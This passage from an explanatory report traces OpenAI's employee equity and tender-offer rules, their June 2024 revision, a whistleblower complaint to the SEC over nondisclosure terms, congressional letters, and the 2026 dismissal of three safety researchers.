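In mid-2024 no stock-market listing was in sight, so employees who wanted cash for their units relied on tender offers. A former employee with $1 million in units but no access to those offers could not use the money to buy a house or move some of it out of a single risky company. Wilson (2026) noted in *AI liquidity* that people at private companies may also owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it to pay the bill.

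Before the reversal, OpenAI had told the departing employee who hired a lawyer that it would exclude him from future share sales if he did not sign. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) quoted exit papers warning that a person with vested units who refused to sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Even people who signed had no guaranteed right to sell, because OpenAI also required sellers to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI".

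Being excluded from share sales might have meant a long delay rather than a total loss. OpenAI had filed draft papers for a stock-market listing by June 2026, according to Wilson, and a listing usually lets holders sell their shares eventually. Someone deciding in 2024 whether to sign an exit agreement could not have counted on a listing.

### Three classes of seller

OpenAI described its rules for share sales in an internal document that CNBC obtained in June 2024. The company had held three tender offers since 2021 and hoped to hold about one a year. Former employees typically sold months after current employees, and in at least two offers they could sell only $2 million each, while current employees could sell $10 million. People who had left for competitors could not join the official offer and had to sell directly to OpenAI or to an investor it had approved in advance.

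If the price stayed the same, a current employee with $10 million in units could sell them all in one round, while a former employee with the same holding would need five. At one round a year, the former employee's last sale would come four years after the first. The delay could be profitable if the price rose, as it did in this period, but the former employee would have to accept the risk of it falling and would depend on OpenAI's goodwill for four more years.

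OpenAI said it used separate groups so that former employees would not hold up the sale for current ones, and so that it would know how much current employees would sell before it committed to terms for the rest. It said it kept people at competitors apart because the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same offer. In earlier offers, that information had included detailed finances and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft.

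The worry about competitors is a good reason to hold a separate sale for former employees, but not to give them a lower limit. A company that cannot find enough buyers might also reasonably let current employees sell first. But a fixed cap of $2 million limits former employees' sales even when investors are willing to buy more.

One lawyer told CNBC there was a "plausible argument" for a lawsuit over OpenAI's treatment of people who had joined competitors. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC he thought OpenAI was being aggressive but was far from the only private company to act this way.

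On 10 June, an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell shares at the same price, whatever they had signed on leaving. This went further than the company's earlier reply to Vox, which had mentioned only where people worked. But some people could still have had a lower limit on how much they could sell and a later date for selling, and OpenAI decided who was eligible.

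### The June 2024 change

The following week, OpenAI dropped most of these distinctions in a document it shared through its equity software. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* reported the new terms.

| Issue | Earlier rules | June 2024 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sales limit | In at least two offers, $10 million for current employees and $2 million for former ones | The same for all sellers |
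| Former employees at competitors | Outside the official offer | Treated like other former employees |
| Fair-market-value redemption | At any time, at OpenAI's sole discretion | OpenAI will not enforce it and will revise its documents |
| More units for sale than buyers want | Current employees sold first, in a separate sale | Current employees have priority |
| Donating units to charity | Probably for current employees only | Not addressed |

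The promise about redemption addressed some former employees' fear of losing their units without payment. They told CNBC that each time they received units, they had to send the US tax authority a form giving the fair market value as $0. They asked whether OpenAI could pay them nothing if it bought the units back at fair market value.

A repurchase at $0 was unlikely. A claim on future profits can be worth nothing for tax purposes when an employee receives it and a great deal five years later, so a $0 value on the tax form did not set the later repurchase price. But OpenAI's own documents governed the valuation. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0. In June it also wrote that it "will not enforce" any forced redemption at fair market value.

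OpenAI was less clear about whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers. In late May, a former employee had asked the company whether it would do so "under any circumstances". The June policy set the same limits for "all sellers", which determined how much people could sell if OpenAI let them take part. CNBC did not report any promise by OpenAI to let everyone take part.

Five senators raised the same point in a letter in July (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would remove any other terms that could penalise employees for speaking out, such as the power to block sales in tender offers. In his reply of 31 July, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so. He did not answer the question about tender offers. This is odd, because the June policy would have let him give a fairly reassuring answer.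 He may have reused an old statement, or OpenAI may have wanted to keep some discretion.

### How later sales worked

The sale to SoftBank in December 2024 was the first good test of the new rules. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, reported that roughly 400 current and former employees could take part, with the same $10 million limit and deadline. Even three founders of Anthropic, who had left OpenAI in 2021 to start a competitor, seemed to qualify. OpenAI had probably not released them from mutual nondisparagement agreements, so it apparently did not exclude people because of those agreements.

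Current employees' priority still mattered because they could count on selling the full $10 million, whereas OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million, their previous limit. According to Goldman's source, holders had about $2 billion of stock eligible for sale, and SoftBank would buy at most $1.6 billion.

If everyone had sold as much as possible, former employees would have borne the whole $400 million shortfall. For example, if 60 of the 400 sellers had left the company and each had offered $10 million, current employees would have sold all of their $1.4 billion, leaving $200 million for the 60 former employees, or about $3.3 million each. That is more than the old cap but only a third of what they wanted to sell.

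By June 2026, OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion, and it was planning another. Wilson, citing these figures from the news site The Information, wrote that both current and former staff had been able to sell. Regularly letting former staff sell is very different from threatening to exclude them from sales, as OpenAI had done before. However, the total does not show how much former employees received or whether OpenAI excluded anyone.

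OpenAI also changed its position on donating equity. Giving stock to charity can bring large tax benefits, and some employees had planned to give away most of theirs. Beth Barnes, the METR researcher whom OpenAI had released from two clauses, wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the company had not let her donate her equity or give it to a colleague. Instead, she made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80% of it, and she sold it all in 2023. OpenAI's equity team later wrote that current and former employees with eligible shares could join a donation round, according to FeedBagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

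It is harder to tell whether OpenAI rewrote the equity documents themselves. Kwon told the senators that the company had updated its "relevant documents" to reflect its promise not to cancel vested equity. No revised Aestas agreement seems to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI also deleted the redemption clause. The company's 2025 restructuring, which replaced its capped-profit structure with ordinary stock, may have made that clause irrelevant, though private companies can also put repurchase rights in ordinary stock plans.

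### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets. The whistleblowers had already filed a formal complaint about OpenAI's agreements with staff, and the letter urged the SEC to investigate.

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible breach of securities law (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024)). Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to do so, breaks the rule. The rule covers private companies such as OpenAI as well as publicly traded ones, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*.

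The rule does not cover every safety concern. An employee who thought OpenAI had misled investors about its safety tests could use it, but one who thought a model was dangerous, and that the company had described it honestly, would need another law.

The whistleblowers made four main allegations about OpenAI's agreements, which Warren and Trahan (2024), a senator and a member of the House of Representatives, later quoted in a letter to Altman:

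- the nondisparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret;
- employees had to give up the financial awards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The secrecy clause and the waiver of money from government investigations in the general release that Vox published fit two of these allegations. But the release also makes an exception for giving information to government agencies, which is hard to reconcile with the allegation that employees needed prior consent. That allegation may come from another document, since the whistleblowers' complaint also covered employment and nondisclosure agreements.

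Having to give up an award discourages people from reporting violations. When the SEC collects more than $1 million in penalties because of a tip, it can pay the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money, or $2 million to $6 million on a $20 million fine. Someone who expects to lose their job, and perhaps their career in a small industry, may not be willing to report a violation without the possibility of an award.

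In their letter, the whistleblowers cited the case of KBR to counter the possible defense that OpenAI had already started to repair its agreements. The SEC sanctioned KBR, an engineering company, in 2015 over a confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to correct the wording and contact people who had signed. Under that precedent, OpenAI's May letters would not have protected it from a penalty for its earlier agreements.

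Recent penalties had been large for a breach that involves only paperwork. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) cited the game company Activision Blizzard, which agreed to pay $35 million in 2023 in a case over exit agreements that required departing employees to tell the company if a regulator contacted them. A unit of JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $18 million in 2024 over confidentiality agreements with clients.

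The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI and to make it tell all past and current employees about its violations and their right to report to the agency, according to *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*, by their law firm, Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto. The May letters had dealt mainly with equity and criticism of the company, so such a notice would have told many people something new.

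An SEC spokesperson told Law360 that the agency does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. Outsiders would learn how the complaint ended only if the SEC brought a case or one of the parties spoke about it.

### Congress asks for the documents

That summer, five senators, four Democrats and an independent, also asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements. Kwon promised in his reply that it would not, except where the agreement was mutual, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024).

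The company's statements the next day were less careful and omitted the exception for mutual agreements. Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that OpenAI had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees back in May" (Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024)). Altman made a similar statement on X and added that the company had also voided its right to cancel vested equity. People with mutual agreements could not safely rely on this broader wording, but it was useful to others because "voided" is much stronger than "does not intend to enforce".

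Bourgeois also said that OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local government agency. She was replying to Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who had long campaigned against agreements that silence whistleblowers. He had written to Altman on 1 August after his staff twice asked OpenAI for records in July and did not receive them.

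Grassley asked for copies of the revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations into the company since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed. This was a good way to test the allegation about prior consent, because any such requests would show that employees thought they needed permission. A lack of requests would prove less, since employees might have been too afraid to ask.

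A week later, Warren and Trahan asked whether OpenAI's employee handbook or the signed agreement would prevail if the two conflicted. Kwon had told the five senators that the handbook now protected reports to government and that staff had had an anonymous hotline, the "Integrity Line", since March 2024. But a company can usually rewrite its handbook whenever it likes, and an employee who has signed a strict contract may not trust a friendlier policy. Warren and Trahan also asked for copies of the notices OpenAI had sent in May and July, and of the documents it had updated.

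Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, welcomed oversight by Congress but thought the five senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the message that employees should keep quiet (Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024)). The lawmakers had set deadlines between 13 and 22 August, but a letter from individual members of Congress does not compel a company to produce anything. Full answers from OpenAI to Grassley's letter and to Warren and Trahan's do not appear to be public.

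Grassley later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would explicitly protect people who develop and deploy AI. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office, cites restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill and reports that 22 groups backed it in a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it.

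### What confidentiality still prevented

None of these changes allowed former employees to publish inside information. Barnes thought confidentiality restricted criticism more than nondisparagement did. She wrote under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that a confidentiality agreement already prohibits criticism based on anything a person observed inside the company, so a nondisparagement clause affects only criticism based on public information.

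The testing of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, shows what she meant. A former employee whom OpenAI had released could say that a week was too short to test a powerful model for catastrophic risks, but could not reveal that OpenAI had squeezed its GPT-4o tests into a week. The public learned this only when The Washington Post reported it that July. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

Barnes was probably right about detailed evidence, but a former insider's general opinion can also matter. When Jan Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, another former employee, told a Senate committee in September 2024 that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that AI companies would make responsible decisions on their own (Saunders (2024)). Neither remark revealed a technical secret, but OpenAI could have called both disparaging, and the May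 letters made it much safer for former employees to say such things.

Barnes also described pressures on critics that are not written into any contract. An AI company can become less willing to work with them, enforce confidentiality against them more strictly, or make life harder for their friends who still work there. She did not remember the threat to her equity ever affecting her decisions. She cared more about being known for keeping agreements, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. She wanted companies to protect employees who report safety concerns, even when doing so requires disclosing something confidential.

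OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for speaking out. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating a security incident at the company's invitation. He said talking to METR was his job. The three then criticised OpenAI publicly and warned that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

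The dispute concerned confidentiality during employment, not an exit agreement. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said he did not yet know enough to judge the dismissals. He said the law generally protects California employees from being fired for reporting wrongdoing to the government or inside their company, but not for taking it to the press or a private group (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). An OpenAI employee with evidence of a safety problem could therefore be legally protected when taking it to a regulator but not when giving it to METR.
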